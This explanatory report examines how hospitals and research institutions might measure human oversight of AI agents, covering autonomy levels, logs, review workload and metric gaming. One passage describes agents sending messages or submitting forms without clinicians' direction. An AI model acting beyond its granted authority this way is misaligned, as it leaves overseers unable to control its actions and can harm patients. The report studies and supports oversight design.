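# Measuring the oversight of AI agents in hospitals and medical research

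## AI agents in hospitals and research institutions

An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that pursues a goal by planning, using software tools and observing the results until it finishes, hands over to a person or stops. Hospitals have begun to use agents to answer patients' calls, update charts and handle insurers' paperwork. Research institutions are trying them for searching literature, querying databases and recruiting trial participants. Much of this work uses the electronic health record (EHR), the software that holds patients' charts and lets clinicians place orders. An agent connected to the EHR can read identifiable patient data, known under the US privacy law HIPAA as protected health information (PHI), and may also be able to change the chart.

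### Risk scores, chatbots and agents

Hospitals used AI before agents appeared, including predictive models, which take in data and return a number. The Epic Sepsis Model, from the electronic health record company Epic, estimates a patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It alerts staff when the risk is high, and nurses and doctors do everything after that.

A chatbot returns an answer. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (2026) describes a related tool that searches a patient's chart and writes up what it finds, in response to requests such as one for a summary of the patient's epilepsy history and treatment over time. If the summary leaves out a drug, the chart is intact, and the clinician has a chance to notice the omission before it affects the patient.

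An agent may complete a task without a person having the chance to check its work. *Agentic AI in Healthcare* (Roberts and Kowalczyk, 2026), an article for the EHR vendors' trade association, gives the example of a colonoscopy referral. A generative assistant might draft a scheduling message, while an agent could find the eligible patient, verify the required information, make contact, offer appointment slots, book one and send the preparation instructions, with no person involved unless it flags a problem. The agent works in a loop of planning, acting, observing the result and adjusting. Each request it makes to another system, such as reading a lab result or placing an order, is a tool call.

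Dinc and Ardic, in *Medical AI Agents for Clinical Decision Support* (2026), divide an agent's functions into planning, action, reflection and memory. Their example is an agent meant to optimise a patient's blood-thinning treatment, which retrieves guidelines, assesses the risk of bleeding, checks for drug interactions and recommends a monitoring programme. Although the agent completes several steps, it only makes a recommendation. Dinc and Ardic treat the line between recommending and executing as critical. An agent's autonomy level is how far it may go past that line without approval.

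Researchers define "AI agent" differently. *A comprehensive survey of AI agents in healthcare* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) covers 223 studies and counts a system as an agent if it has at least one of four properties: steps whose results shape later steps, calls to outside tools or databases, memory carried from step to step, or several modules with delegated roles. It excludes static prediction and single-turn question answering. Under this definition, a chatbot that consults one database before replying could qualify, even though it changes nothing. A definition that requires the full loop of acting and using the results to choose the next action is more useful for oversight, because institutions have to supervise a sequence of actions. The survey also clarifies that whether a system is an agent depends on its whole design, so the same language model can be part of a chatbot in one department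 and an agent in another.

### A prescription refill, step by step

Suppose a patient phones her clinic and asks for three more months of levothyroxine, a thyroid hormone that is only safe to take with periodic blood tests. The clinic uses an AI agent to handle such requests.

The agent confirms who is calling and reads the patient's current medication list, diagnoses, recent notes and date of last visit. It then looks up the thyroid results. *Implementation of an Integrated, Clinical Decision Support Tool*, a study of refill requests for blood-pressure drugs, describes these as the checks a careful clinician would make, but notes that they are unlikely to happen when the inbox is overflowing and no system supports them. The agent continues if the thyroid test is recent and normal, but should hand the case to a person if it is missing or abnormal.

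Next the agent drafts the order, with drug, dose, quantity and pharmacy. The clinic's own rules matter most at this step. *Evaluating Medical LLMs by Levels of Autonomy* (2025) describes supervised agents that leave orders as drafts and messages in a queue until a human signs off. A clinic could instead let the agent send the order straight to the pharmacy, which would be a delegated action, meaning one that an agent carries out without approval of the particular case. Finally, the agent tells the patient what has happened. It should also have confirmed the action with her before executing it, according to the scoring guide for *PatientAgentBench* (2026), a test for agents that deal with patients directly. The test also requires the right drug, an appropriate pharmacy and a valid entitlement to the refill.

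The table marks where each step touches patient data and where it changes the record. It follows a distinction in *PhysicianBench* (Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues, 2026), which tested agents on physicians' tasks in a working EHR environment. Read calls, such as a search for lab results, leave the record unchanged, while write calls, such as a new medication order, modify it.

| Step | Patient data | The record |
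|---|---|---|
| Confirm the caller's identity | Reads identifying details | No change |
| Read medications, diagnoses, notes, last visit | Reads PHI | No change |
| Check lab results | Reads PHI | No change |
| Draft the order | Uses PHI already read | Changes if the EHR saves the draft |
| Ask a clinician for approval | Shows PHI to the reviewer | Gains an active order only when the clinician signs |
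| Or submit without approval | Sends PHI to the pharmacy | Gains an active order at once |
| Message the patient | Sends PHI to the patient | Gains a message, if the EHR stores it |

A prescription refill is a short task, but tasks in PhysicianBench needed 27 tool calls on average, so a clinician who sees only the finished draft does not see the many steps that produced it.

Services already in operation cover different parts of this sequence. At MUSC Health, an academic health system in South Carolina, a voice agent called Emily verifies the patient's identity, looks up the prescription's status and logs the refill request in the Epic record (Pennic, 2026, *MUSC Health Expands Epic-Integrated AI Agent “Emily” to Retail and Specialty Pharmacy*), which is a much smaller act than ordering a drug.

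Doctronic, a service that Utah admitted to a programme for testing new technology under relaxed rules, goes further. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) describes its design. For each group of medicines, the company's physicians review the first 250 requests before anything goes out and the next 1,000 afterwards. After that, the system works alone unless its own rules require it to call a clinician. Company data show 2,317 requests from January to September 2026, of which the AI completed fewer than 600. Levothyroxine is on its list of about 190 medicines. Yet researchers writing in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, whom Nonalgorithmic quotes, found nothing in the public materials to show that the system can see lab results or physicians' notes: "Rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see." If they are right, the system lacks what the third row of the table describes,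 and the safeguards in the later rows cannot make up for it.

### The kinds of agent in use in late 2026

*Documentation* is the most familiar use, but it fits the definition of an agent least well. *Mount Sinai Medical Center Extends Epic's Ambient AI to Inpatient Nursing* (Pennic, 2026) reports that the center was the first health system in Florida to launch Epic's Chart with Art for inpatient nurses. The tool is "ambient", meaning that it listens during care and drafts documentation from what it hears. A tool that only drafts text for a nurse to check has no loop and takes no action, though vendors often market such tools as agents.

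Hyperscribe, from the EHR company Canvas Medical, uses the audio of a visit to update the patient's chart. *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (2026) lists Hyperscribe's five stages: it transcribes the audio, turns the transcript into instructions, fills in the details of each instruction, converts the instructions into chart actions such as Diagnose, Prescribe or Lab Order, and logs every stage. The developers limited it to a fixed set of actions, and a reviewer can inspect what each stage produced.

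*Scheduling* and other phone work is probably where patients meet agents most often. MUSC Health's agent Emily had handled more than 2.2 million calls about appointments and access since 2024 before MUSC Health extended it to pharmacies. Amazon sells a competing product, Connect Health, whose agents can book an appointment, take a refill request and answer a question about parking in one call, and transfer urgent concerns to staff. It has cut about a minute from calls that averaged four minutes at UC San Diego Health, according to company figures in *Amazon is giving its patient-facing AI agents more to do* (Kayser, 2026). The staff time saved came from verifying patients' identity, so the figure is weak evidence of how well the agents book appointments.

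*Prior authorisation* is an insurer's advance agreement to pay for a treatment. Roberts and Kowalczyk explain that a hospital's agent could watch for orders that need it, collect the supporting documents, check the insurer's criteria, submit the request and follow it up. Cohere Health automates the decision itself. The company reports that it handles more than 12 million requests a year and approves 90% of them automatically. In *AI agents in clinical practice*, Xu, Ko and Kvedar (2026) want these figures independently audited. For *coding*, the translation of a visit into billing codes, they list IntelliCare, which fills in the codes in advance within the TrakCare EHR.

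There are fewer examples from research. The publisher Wolters Kluwer has announced an Ovid agent that retrieves evidence, tracks an expert panel's deliberations and drafts guideline recommendations. Xu, Li and colleagues describe EHRFlow, in which several agents split a physician's request into smaller analyses of a patient database. They warn that a mistake in the code such systems generate can cause them to select the wrong group of patients. Grove AI's agent Grace phones possible participants in clinical trials, screens them and books appointments for those who qualify.

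Most of these products have little evidence behind them. Of the 29 agents in the table that Xu, Ko and Kvedar compiled, 20 have no peer-reviewed evaluation, and the other nine have only early tests, simulations or observational claims. None has a prospective study of its effect on clinical work. A list of commercial products may also miss some of the agents a hospital runs, because Epic's customers can build their own in a tool called Agent Factory. Landi (2026) reports in *Epic launches Connectors to link its AI tools with third-party apps* that an October 2026 addition lets these custom agents and Epic's own perform tasks in other companies' applications.

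### Evaluation, governance and oversight

People use the terms evaluation, governance and oversight loosely, but the differences between them matter for measurement. Evaluation scores a system at one time on a given set of cases. Governance is the management of the system from the decision to adopt it to the decision to retire it. Oversight is the part of governance in which an institution uses human and technical means to check, correct and stop the agent as it works. A clinician who rejects a draft order exercises oversight, and a permission setting that blocks orders for opioids is a technical form of it.

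An evaluation can go out of date even if the system doesn't change. At 24 US hospitals, the Epic Sepsis Model's alerts rose by 43% within three weeks of the first COVID-19 case, according to Xu, Ko and Kvedar. The patients had changed, and no one could have predicted the increase from the previous year's score.

*End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team evaluated and governed Hyperscribe, an AI agent built into an electronic health record system. Twenty clinicians wrote scoring criteria for 823 cases, and the team used them to score seven versions of the agent. The median score rose from 84% to about 95%. To govern the agent in live use, the team collected comments from clinicians and acted on them. One clinician reported that when a patient described her father's psychiatric problems, the agent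 recorded them as hers. The engineers traced the fault to vague instructions about who was speaking, rewrote them and changed the speech-recognition supplier, and complaints of that kind fell. Over three months, the share of comments that reported errors dropped from 79% to 30%.

These results call for caution because four of the nine authors work at Canvas Medical and there were only 107 comments. The scores also jumped when the system switched to newer underlying models, which the authors think did more to raise them than their changes to instructions and data formats. Still, the case of the father's illness shows how an error of that sort can be found through use and then repaired.

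Unlike a junior colleague, an AI agent works too fast for anyone to watch each step, so Roberts and Kowalczyk argue that the log has to serve as the means of supervision. *Evaluating Medical LLMs by Levels of Autonomy* specifies that the log must record the data the agent accessed, the tools it called and their settings, and the person who approved the final action. *Agentic Safety and Guardrails*, a chapter in a guide for academic medical centres, describes clinicians who discover that an agent has sent a message or submitted a form without their direction. The chapter counts such a surprise as a safety event even if the action was correct, because a person who does not know what an agent can do cannot reliably oversee it.

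### Who is responsible

In a hospital, responsibility for an agent usually falls to four parties. The vendor builds it, supplies or selects the underlying model, and issues updates. A clinical owner, such as the head of primary care for the refill agent, decides what it is for, which cases it must hand over, and who reviews its drafts. IT security gives it an account, limits what that account can read and write, and keeps the logs. An AI committee approves the agent for use, reviews it later, and can withdraw it. Where drugs are involved, *Artificial Intelligence Should Not Prescribe Alone*, an editorial on pharmacy practice, argues that pharmacists should also have a role, governing such systems as well as verifying individual recommendations.

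Research involves different roles. The principal investigator, the scientist who leads a study, is responsible for its conduct and results, including any analysis an agent performed. An ethics board, called an institutional review board in the United States, decides whether a study on people may go ahead and what participants must consent to. A data custodian controls access to a dataset and sets the terms of its use.

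Davis (2026), in *Implementing AI in Academic Medicine*, the guide that contains the chapter on agents, warns against using a single set of rules for patient care and research. Researchers work around rules that are strict enough for patient care, while looser rules suited to research let clinical tools through without the scrutiny that patients need. But Davis finds that both settings raise the same five questions: who may use which data, what security the system needs, which ethical and legal duties apply, how staff learn to use the system, and who manages it from first request to retirement.

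When a physician wrongly renews a drug, the patient can turn to a named clinician with a licence, a licensing board and an insurer. In Utah's refill programme, which uses Doctronic, Nonalgorithmic reports that five parties share the responsibility: the company that built the system, a doctor under contract who checked some previous requests, the state agency, the pharmacy, and the patient, who agreed to the terms of service. *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026) reports that five AI specialists, none of them a doctor, oversee the programme, and that the head of the state's medical licensing board learned of it from the news. Established hospitals are now joining the state's AI pilots. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) names Intermountain and University of Utah Health among those that have signed on.

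Even within one institution, the same tool can serve both patient care and research. The chart search tool that summarises a patient's epilepsy for a neurologist is also used to judge whether patients meet the criteria for a trial. Both uses involve the same software and chart, but the second is part of a study with its own investigator, ethics board and conditions on the data. The hospital's approval of the tool for patient care does not determine whether the study may use it.

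## Why oversight of agents should be measured, and the objections

The case for measuring the oversight of agents rests on four premises:

1. An agent's error can take effect before anyone reads it.
2. People cannot check every action closely once there are thousands a day.
3. Approval on one date does not last, because models, instructions and workflows change.
4. Nobody can verify that "a human is in the loop", or compare the arrangement with a limit, without counting something.

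If these premises hold, an institution needs defined oversight metrics (counts, rates or times that show whether oversight is working), limits for those metrics, and a person who acts when a metric crosses its limit. However, some premises are stronger than others, and some critics accept most of them but prefer a different remedy.

### Errors that take effect unread

In their evidence map of clinical agents, Xu and colleagues explain that a transcription mistake in an older system leaves a flawed note, while the same mistake in an agent's workflow can lead straight to medication orders that go out before a clinician intervenes. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) adds that some wrong actions are hard or impossible to reverse.

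Whether this applies to a particular agent depends on how the institution set it up. If the refill agent can send orders without approval, a patient may collect the wrong tablets the same afternoon. Reversibility also matters, because a clerk can usually rebook an appointment but nobody can undo a dose the patient has already swallowed. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* therefore recommends placing human review before irreversible or high-consequence actions, instead of adding a nominal check at the end.

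Having AI write medical documentation is riskier than it looks. An interviewee in *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now* (2026) warned that an AI writing patient histories straight into permanent records would make "terrible mistakes" over enough patients. Such a mistake may do no harm until another clinician relies on the entry months later.

This premise alone supports adding a control, such as a permission setting that blocks orders. Measurement is necessary to learn how many actions bypass approval and how often the block fails.

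### More actions than people can read

Suppose a hospital's agents complete 3,000 tasks a day. Reviewing each task for two minutes would take 100 hours, or more than twelve eight-hour shifts. Reviewing each for 20 seconds would take about two shifts, but 20 seconds is barely enough to open a chart. If each task needs 27 tool calls, the average in PhysicianBench, a reviewer would have to check 81,000 calls a day to follow the agents' work.

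Reviewers' attention is a further problem. *Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health* (2026), which draws on 350,000 conversations with an AI coaching tool, argues that as a system becomes more accurate, its reviewers stop exercising judgment and start watching for rare errors, which people do badly. It proposes that clinicians investigate flagged conversations and track overall quality. The people proposing this deployed such a tool, so they have an interest in lighter review. Clinicians would also need to review a random sample of unflagged conversations, because otherwise nobody would see the errors that the flagging misses.

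Mache, Klimaschewski and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 doctors and nurses in Germany for *Healthcare Professionals' Perspectives on Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Work*. The interviewees expected agents to save time on paperwork but create new work in supervision. "The work doesn't really go away. It just shifts," one nurse said. These views were mostly expectations, not experiences of working with agents.

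In some settings, such as a clinic with thirty refill requests a day, staff can read every draft an agent writes. The clinic still needs to know whether they catch mistakes, which researchers can test by planting errors among the drafts.

### Approval that goes out of date

According to *A Futures Framework for Clinical AI Governance* (Yang, Liu and Liu, 2026), regulators designed their approval models for fairly stable products with a defined use. The US Food and Drug Administration now lets manufacturers of AI-enabled devices plan some changes in advance, but this works best for foreseeable changes. Incident reports are a poor safeguard because they capture distinct events and miss a slow decline. Testing before deployment is also incomplete. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* points out that developers build agents to work without step-by-step instructions, so nobody can list every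 sequence of actions beforehand.

Although the Epic Sepsis Model is not an agent, the 43% rise in its alerts early in the pandemic is good evidence that a system's behaviour can shift quickly after approval. Xu and colleagues report that the number of patients in the hospitals fell by 35%. If the two figures cover the same period, alerts per patient more than doubled, so the raw count understates the change. The rise is only weak evidence that the model became less accurate, because COVID-19 made patients severely ill and many of the extra alerts may have been correct.

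The way an agent works can also change. Xu and colleagues describe drift in which an agent checks its work less consistently or takes a different number of steps on repeated runs. Detecting this drift requires a baseline from many runs, which most monitoring systems lack.

An alternative is to repeat the approval whenever something changes. The American Medical Association (AMA) wants this for insurers' AI review tools, with annual reviews and additional audits after significant changes to models, training data or clinical guidelines, according to Physicians Practice's *AMA adopts new policies to keep AI under physician oversight* (2026). Because these audits depend on someone announcing a change, they can miss a change in the patients, or in how carefully busy staff read drafts, for up to a year.

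### What "a human in the loop" can mean

*Artificial Intelligence Should Not Prescribe Alone* points out that human oversight can mean anything from a quick click on an alert to an independent clinical assessment with authority to reject the AI's recommendation. *VITAL* (2026), a framework for validating agents in drug development and clinical trials, treats human review as a control that itself needs testing, because workload, missing information or a badly placed approval step can weaken it.

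A doctor's signature on a decision can involve very little review. In 2023 ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, reported that an algorithm at the US insurer Cigna flagged claims whose test did not match the diagnosis, and that company doctors then signed the denials in batches. Over two months in 2022 they denied more than 300,000 requests, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One doctor rejected 121,000 in two months, which at that average is about 40 hours' work. Doctors had signed every denial, so an audit that checked only for signatures would have found nothing wrong. Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and said it had created the system to speed up payment for routine screenings. The algorithm was not an AI agent, but a hospital that requires a signature on an agent's orders relies on the same kind of sign-off.

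An inspector who sat beside one of the doctors for ten minutes would have discovered such a practice without counting anything. But such observation cannot easily show whether reviews are faster than last month, or which of forty clinics has fallen below an agreed minimum. The fourth premise is therefore right about comparison, but it overstates how much verification depends on counting.

### From the premises to a metric

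A usable metric specifies what is counted, the total it is divided by, the period, the records used, the limit, and who acts when the limit is exceeded. For the refill agent, a clinic could count the levothyroxine orders the agent sent each week without a thyroid test result from the past year, and divide by all the levothyroxine orders it sent that week. The limit might be zero, and the head of primary care would be responsible for suspending the agent's permission to send orders after a single breach.

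Later evidence can test much of the argument. Logs can show how many actions took effect without anyone reading them, experiments can show whether reviewers miss more errors as volume rises, and rerunning the same cases after an update can show whether the agent's behaviour has changed. The claim about comparison is a matter of logic, because checking an arrangement against a numerical limit requires a number. The argument also assumes that measuring oversight leads to safer care. None of the 29 agents that Xu and colleagues catalogued has prospective evidence of its effect on clinical work, so the nearest evidence is the mixed results of older hospital targets.

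### Goodhart's law and the emergency department clock

*Beyond Targets* (Hamblin and Shuker, 2020) puts Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, in plain English: "once a measure becomes a target it ceases to be a good measure." A measure usually stands in for an aim, and it stops reflecting that aim when people pursue the number instead.

In 2009 New Zealand's government set a target of admitting, discharging or transferring 95% of emergency patients within six hours. *Gaming New Zealand's Emergency Department Target* (Tenbensel, Jones and colleagues, 2019) studied four hospitals through their records and 68 interviews. Staff at all four described "clock-stopping", or recording patients as having left the department while they were still there. Hospitals also moved patients close to the limit into short-stay units, where their time no longer counted towards the target.

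The records showed traces of this. Among patients with a recorded stay of 360 to 369 minutes, about a tenth should have stayed exactly 360, but at one hospital the share reached 24%. By 2012, the share of admitted patients leaving in the last 15 minutes before the limit was about four percentage points higher than in the intervals on either side at three hospitals, and more than eight points higher at the fourth. One hospital included among its emergency patients those whom family doctors had referred straight to its short-stay unit, so 24% of its emergency patients had a recorded stay of under 15 minutes. Its official performance rose from 55.5% to 97.8%.

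*Space, place and (waiting) time* describes how English hospitals distorted care to meet targets for planned treatment by taking patients who had waited longest before those with more urgent needs.

Yet targets also did some good. In New Zealand, the real improvements came in the first 18 months, before gaming intensified. *Saving Lives by Tying Hands* (Gruber, Hoe and Stoye, 2023) found that England's four-hour emergency target shortened affected patients' stays by 21 minutes and reduced mortality by 14%. However, *National targets, process transformation and local consequences in an NHS emergency department* cites a systematic review in which the same target did not consistently improve clinical outcomes. Measurement is still worthwhile despite Goodhart's law, though a number deserves less trust as more comes to depend on it.

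Some of these tricks would be harder with agents because software records the time of each action automatically, but others would still be easy. A manager who wants a lower error rate can add thousands of trivial tasks to the total, much as the New Zealand hospital added very short stays. If a hospital requires reviewers to spend 30 seconds on each order, they can leave the order open without reading it, and approval times will cluster just past 30 seconds.

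Tenbensel and colleagues recommend independent verification, which New Zealand's target lacked. They also found that senior managers' strategies explained the heaviest gaming better than frontline staff's motives did. This suggests that the people who check a metric should not report to the managers whose performance it measures. Hamblin and Shuker caution that verification itself takes resources, and they expect less gaming where local services help choose the aims.

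### Easy numbers, cost and early limits

Institutions tend to measure what is easy to count. Cigna's monthly scorecards showed how fast its reviewers cleared cases. A later ProPublica report, republished by the US physicians' campaign group PNHP, describes dashboards that allowed four minutes for a prior authorisation. Medical directors complained that they could not do the job well in that time.

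Hospitals could make the same mistake with agents. Mache and colleagues warn against judging agents only by time saved, tasks automated or throughput, and would also measure the burden of checking them. The pharmacists' editorial lists outcomes that are harder to measure, such as intercepted prescribing errors, preventable drug harm and treatment delays. Someone has to read charts to measure these, so better metrics strengthen the objection about cost.

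Xu and colleagues argue that computing and monitoring costs are hardest on smaller practices and safety-net organisations, which serve many patients with little or no insurance. They give no figures, but simple arithmetic supports the claim. If a reviewer finds no errors in a random sample of 300 cases, the hospital can be about 95% confident that the true error rate is below 1%. At five minutes a case, the review takes 25 hours. The sample needed is nearly the same whether the agent handles 1,000 cases a month or 100,000, so a small rural hospital spends far more review time per case the agent handles. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes that even for large institutions, the cost of effective oversight can undermine the reason for using agents at all.

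Existing pharmacy and medication-safety committees can do the work without a new AI committee, as the pharmacists' editorial suggests. A hospital can also use fewer agents, or restrict them to tasks where errors are easy to reverse. If it cannot afford to check an agent's actions, it has no good basis for believing them safe. The objection is therefore a better argument for outside funding, or for a smaller role for agents, than for using agents without measuring their oversight. Cost remains a problem, because poorer hospitals may have to go without benefits that richer ones receive.

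Numerical limits may also be premature. Xu and colleagues note that nobody has formally defined which real-world data are appropriate for evaluating agents, so a universal limit of, say, 2% errors would have little basis. The case against provisional local limits is weaker, because a hospital that keeps an agent running already tolerates some error rate, whether or not it knows the figure. It can base its first limit on its own staff's error rate before the agent was introduced. Where a single mistake could be grave, as with unapproved opioid orders, it can set the limit at zero without waiting for data. Tenbensel and colleagues advise adapting targets that show signs of becoming less effective after two or three years.

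### Clinical judgment and qualitative review

Scheduling and billing have fairly clear criteria for success, but in clinical reasoning, Xu and colleagues write, "the process is the outcome". Two good physicians may disagree about whether to raise a frail patient's dose. If one of them rejects an agent's proposal to raise it, the hospital cannot say with confidence whether the physician caught an error or overrode a sound recommendation.

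This is a reason to prefer qualitative review, in which people read whole cases, interview staff and discuss what went wrong. Hamblin and Shuker lean towards this approach because they favour learning over control, though they would keep measures to track progress on locally agreed aims. Qualitative review can find failures that nobody thought to count, such as when Hyperscribe confused a father's illness with the patient's. In New Zealand, staff told the interviewer about gaming without being asked, and their accounts explained why two very different hospitals gamed the most.

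When decisions are rare and depend heavily on judgment, a hospital probably learns more from reading every case than from a percentage. But with thousands of refills, reviewers who read only a handful could easily miss a fault that affects one order in 500, and they would not be able to tell whether it was becoming more common.

### Keeping agents advisory

Others would let agents recommend or draft but never act. In June 2026, according to Physicians Practice, AMA delegates adopted the principle that AI should be an assistive tool, not an autonomous decision-maker. *Artificial Intelligence Should Not Prescribe Alone* would bar agents from independently starting, stopping or substantially changing high-risk treatments such as insulin, opioids and anticoagulants. The paper discusses MIRA, an agent that prescribed medicines for simulated cases in a test version of an EHR. Its safety results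 were encouraging, but it was least accurate in specifying the route (how the patient takes the drug). For research, *Artificial Intelligence Readiness in Clinical Trial Operations* generally advises against fully autonomous action on critical tasks. Much current practice is equally cautious. "We don't like autonomy here," said one interviewee in *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now*.

The position also has a moral basis. The clinicians whom Mache and colleagues interviewed expected to answer for an agent's mistakes, and it seems unfair to hold people responsible for decisions they did not make. Liu and Liu (2026) propose a scale of autonomy in *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action*, but they treat its higher levels as optional and accept that an advisory role may remain the right one for an agent.

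For high-risk drugs this is the most convincing alternative, because an error in an order cannot reach the patient unless a person lets it through. But it makes the hospital depend more on that person. If a clinician signs 300 drafts in an afternoon without reading them, the agent is in effect prescribing. To guard against this, the pharmacists' editorial recommends that hospitals give reviewers enough time and authority, and track how often they override the system.

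Limiting every agent to advice also has drawbacks. *Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health* argues that clinician review of every reply would remove much of the value of support between therapy sessions. The German clinicians were more willing to delegate scheduling than clinical decisions. According to Bruce (2026), in *AMA*, the AMA's later framework allows for agents to earn clinical authority through evidence. An agent that only advises needs fewer metrics than one that acts, but its safety depends on the catch rate, the share of its wrong proposals that reviewers stop.

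## How much an agent is allowed to do: levels of autonomy

The metrics an agent needs depend on what it may do without asking. Liu and Liu's 2026 scale has five levels of autonomy, which the table applies to the refill agent.

| Level | Name | What the refill agent would do | Who decides that an order goes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| A0 | Informational support | Show the latest thyroid result | A clinician, who writes the order |
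| A1 | Advisory decision support | Recommend renewal at the same dose | A clinician, who writes the order |
| A2 | Human-confirmed execution | Prepare the order and hold it for confirmation | A clinician, for each patient |
| A3 | Bounded delegated action | Send the order if the test is recent and normal and the dose is unchanged | The clinic, in advance, through the limits it sets |
| A4 | Adaptive autonomous management | Manage the treatment for months, ordering tests and adjusting the dose | The clinic, in advance, though the agent adapts the plan |

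An agent's level of autonomy depends mainly on whether it can execute the action and whether a person authorises each case. Liu and Liu also describe how strongly the agent influences the decision, how far ahead its actions reach, and whether it can adapt its own scope. The ability to adapt its scope presumably separates A4 from A3, since both levels let the agent act without approval of each case.

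At A1, a clinician who agrees with the agent must still choose the drug, dose and pharmacy herself, and she may notice a mistake while doing so. At A2, the order is ready to submit, so agreeing becomes easier than disagreeing. Liu and Liu require her authorisation to be explicit, informed and specific to the case.

At A3, unlike A2, the clinic approves a rule instead of each patient's order. If the rule wrongly accepts three-year-old thyroid tests, the mistake affects every patient it covers. *A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry* also puts its main division at this point, between advice and delegated execution. German doctors and nurses interviewed by Mache and colleagues drew a similar line, without being prompted, between consulting a tool and delegating work to it.

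### Classifying tasks, not products

Liu and Liu assign an autonomy level to a task and an action within a particular workflow, because one product can operate at several levels. The refill agent might display test results (A0), prepare orders for confirmation (A2) and send appointment reminders without approval (A3). If the clinic labelled the whole product A2, it would overlook the reminders.

The level can also change while the software stays the same. For each group of medicines, Doctronic's service in Utah starts at A2, with physicians reviewing requests in advance. It moves to A3 once they review requests only afterwards, and stays there when routine review ends. Because A3 covers both situations, a hospital has to record separately whether anyone checks the agent's work after the fact.

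Liu and Liu would keep such details in an "automation scope of practice", a record of the agent's permissions and operating conditions. *Enhancing Physician Resilience to Generative AI* describes how an institution could write one. Staff divide the workflow into tasks and give each task a provisional tier, based on how risky and urgent it is, how easily someone can verify the output, and how much it depends on a physician's judgment. They then require closer review where clinical harm could be severe or irreversible, or where the output is uncertain, and name who may act on the output and who must supervise.

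Other proposals divide permissions more finely. *ClinGuard* (2026), a framework for agents that coordinate care, grants autonomy separately for each combination of task type, care-pathway version and hospital unit. Permission to arrange nursing-home places for one ward would not extend to the next. Twenty tasks, three pathway versions and ten units could produce 600 permissions, which someone has to keep up to date. *The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare* (Jia, Evans and Porter, 2025) divides by patient, so that the AI acts alone on cases that meet set criteria and assists clinicians with the rest.

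### How serious a mistake would be

Liu and Liu's levels do not reflect how much harm an error could do. An order for a moisturising cream and an order for insulin are both A2 if a clinician confirms them. The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, an August 2026 discussion paper that sets no requirements, has one axis for how independently the software acts and another for how serious the consequences would be if someone relied on a wrong output.

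Crowell's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists four positions on the activity axis:

- information that does not direct action, such as a cardiovascular risk score
- information that directs action, such as strongly worded advice to seek emergency care
- action under a health professional's supervision
- fully autonomous action.

A2 corresponds to supervised action. A3 is harder to place because it is unclear whether a written protocol and later checks would count as supervision.

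The consequences axis distinguishes between actions that an agent takes with equal independence. Prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat carries less risk than starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke, even with similar supervision. According to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), the FDA also ranks some advice high on the scale, such as how to adjust insulin or whether to go to hospital with chest pain. A "talk to your doctor" disclaimer does not make such advice less directive. According to Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), making advice more specific or personal can be enough to make it more directive.

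Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, compares the two axes to the probability and severity of harm in ordinary device safety analysis. The comparison works if probability means the chance that a wrong output hurts someone, because greater independence leaves fewer people in a position to stop a wrong output, even though it does not make wrong outputs more frequent. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA does not specify how much scrutiny each part of the grid would bring, so a hospital can use the grid to rank its agents but not to choose their controls.

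In their survey, Xu and colleagues sort uses into four tiers of potential harm: R0 for administrative and operational work, R1 for information given to patients, R2 for clinical decision support, and R3 for direct intervention or time-critical action. They combine these tiers with their own autonomy scale. For an agent that executes actions through "gates", they suggest narrow permissions, automatic rule checks, human authorisation for high-risk steps, and a way to undo actions where feasible. For an agent that executes whole tasks alone, they suggest a fixed scope, continuous monitoring, an immediate stop mechanism and full logs.

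Xu and colleagues also label their levels with the letter A, but a draft order awaiting a signature is A1 on their scale and A2 on Liu and Liu's. A contract that permits "A2" could therefore mean either that a clinician must sign every order or that the agent may send routine ones itself. The meaning of "delegated" also varies. *An Empirical Study of Agent Skills for Healthcare* (2026) sorted 557 publicly available skills (packages of instructions that extend what an agent can do). It placed 244 at a level called "delegated execution", but many of these only produce summaries or assessments, which Liu and Liu would probably class as A0 or A1.

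The same study concludes that autonomy alone does not fully determine risk. *Artificial Intelligence Readiness in Clinical Trial Operations* reaches this conclusion for research and considers autonomy separately from impact on the trial. An AI that summarises internal paperwork and one that explains a consent form to a participant may have equal autonomy, but a mistake in the explanation could undermine the participant's consent.

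### Authority, ability and the Autonomy Index

An agent's authority, meaning what an institution permits it to do, is separate from the ability it has shown. The Autonomy Index is the share of workflow steps that an agent completes correctly without help, so it measures ability, despite its name. An agent with a perfect index may not be allowed to send anything, and a careless administrator can give full sending permission to an agent that performs poorly.

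The index is also a flawed measure of ability because it doesn't account for the consequences of what the agent does. Suppose a refill takes ten steps and the agent completes nine of them correctly without help, for an index of 90%. The failed step could be the choice of pharmacy, which would mean a phone call for the patient, or the thyroid test, which could leave her on the wrong dose for months. The index also gives the same score for safely handing over an abnormal result as for dangerously ignoring it, because in neither case does the agent complete the step correctly without help.

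An agent that scores well on each step can still fail often over a whole task. If it gets each step right 95% of the time and its errors are independent, it will complete a 27-step task without a mistake only about 25% of the time (0.95²⁷ ≈ 0.25).

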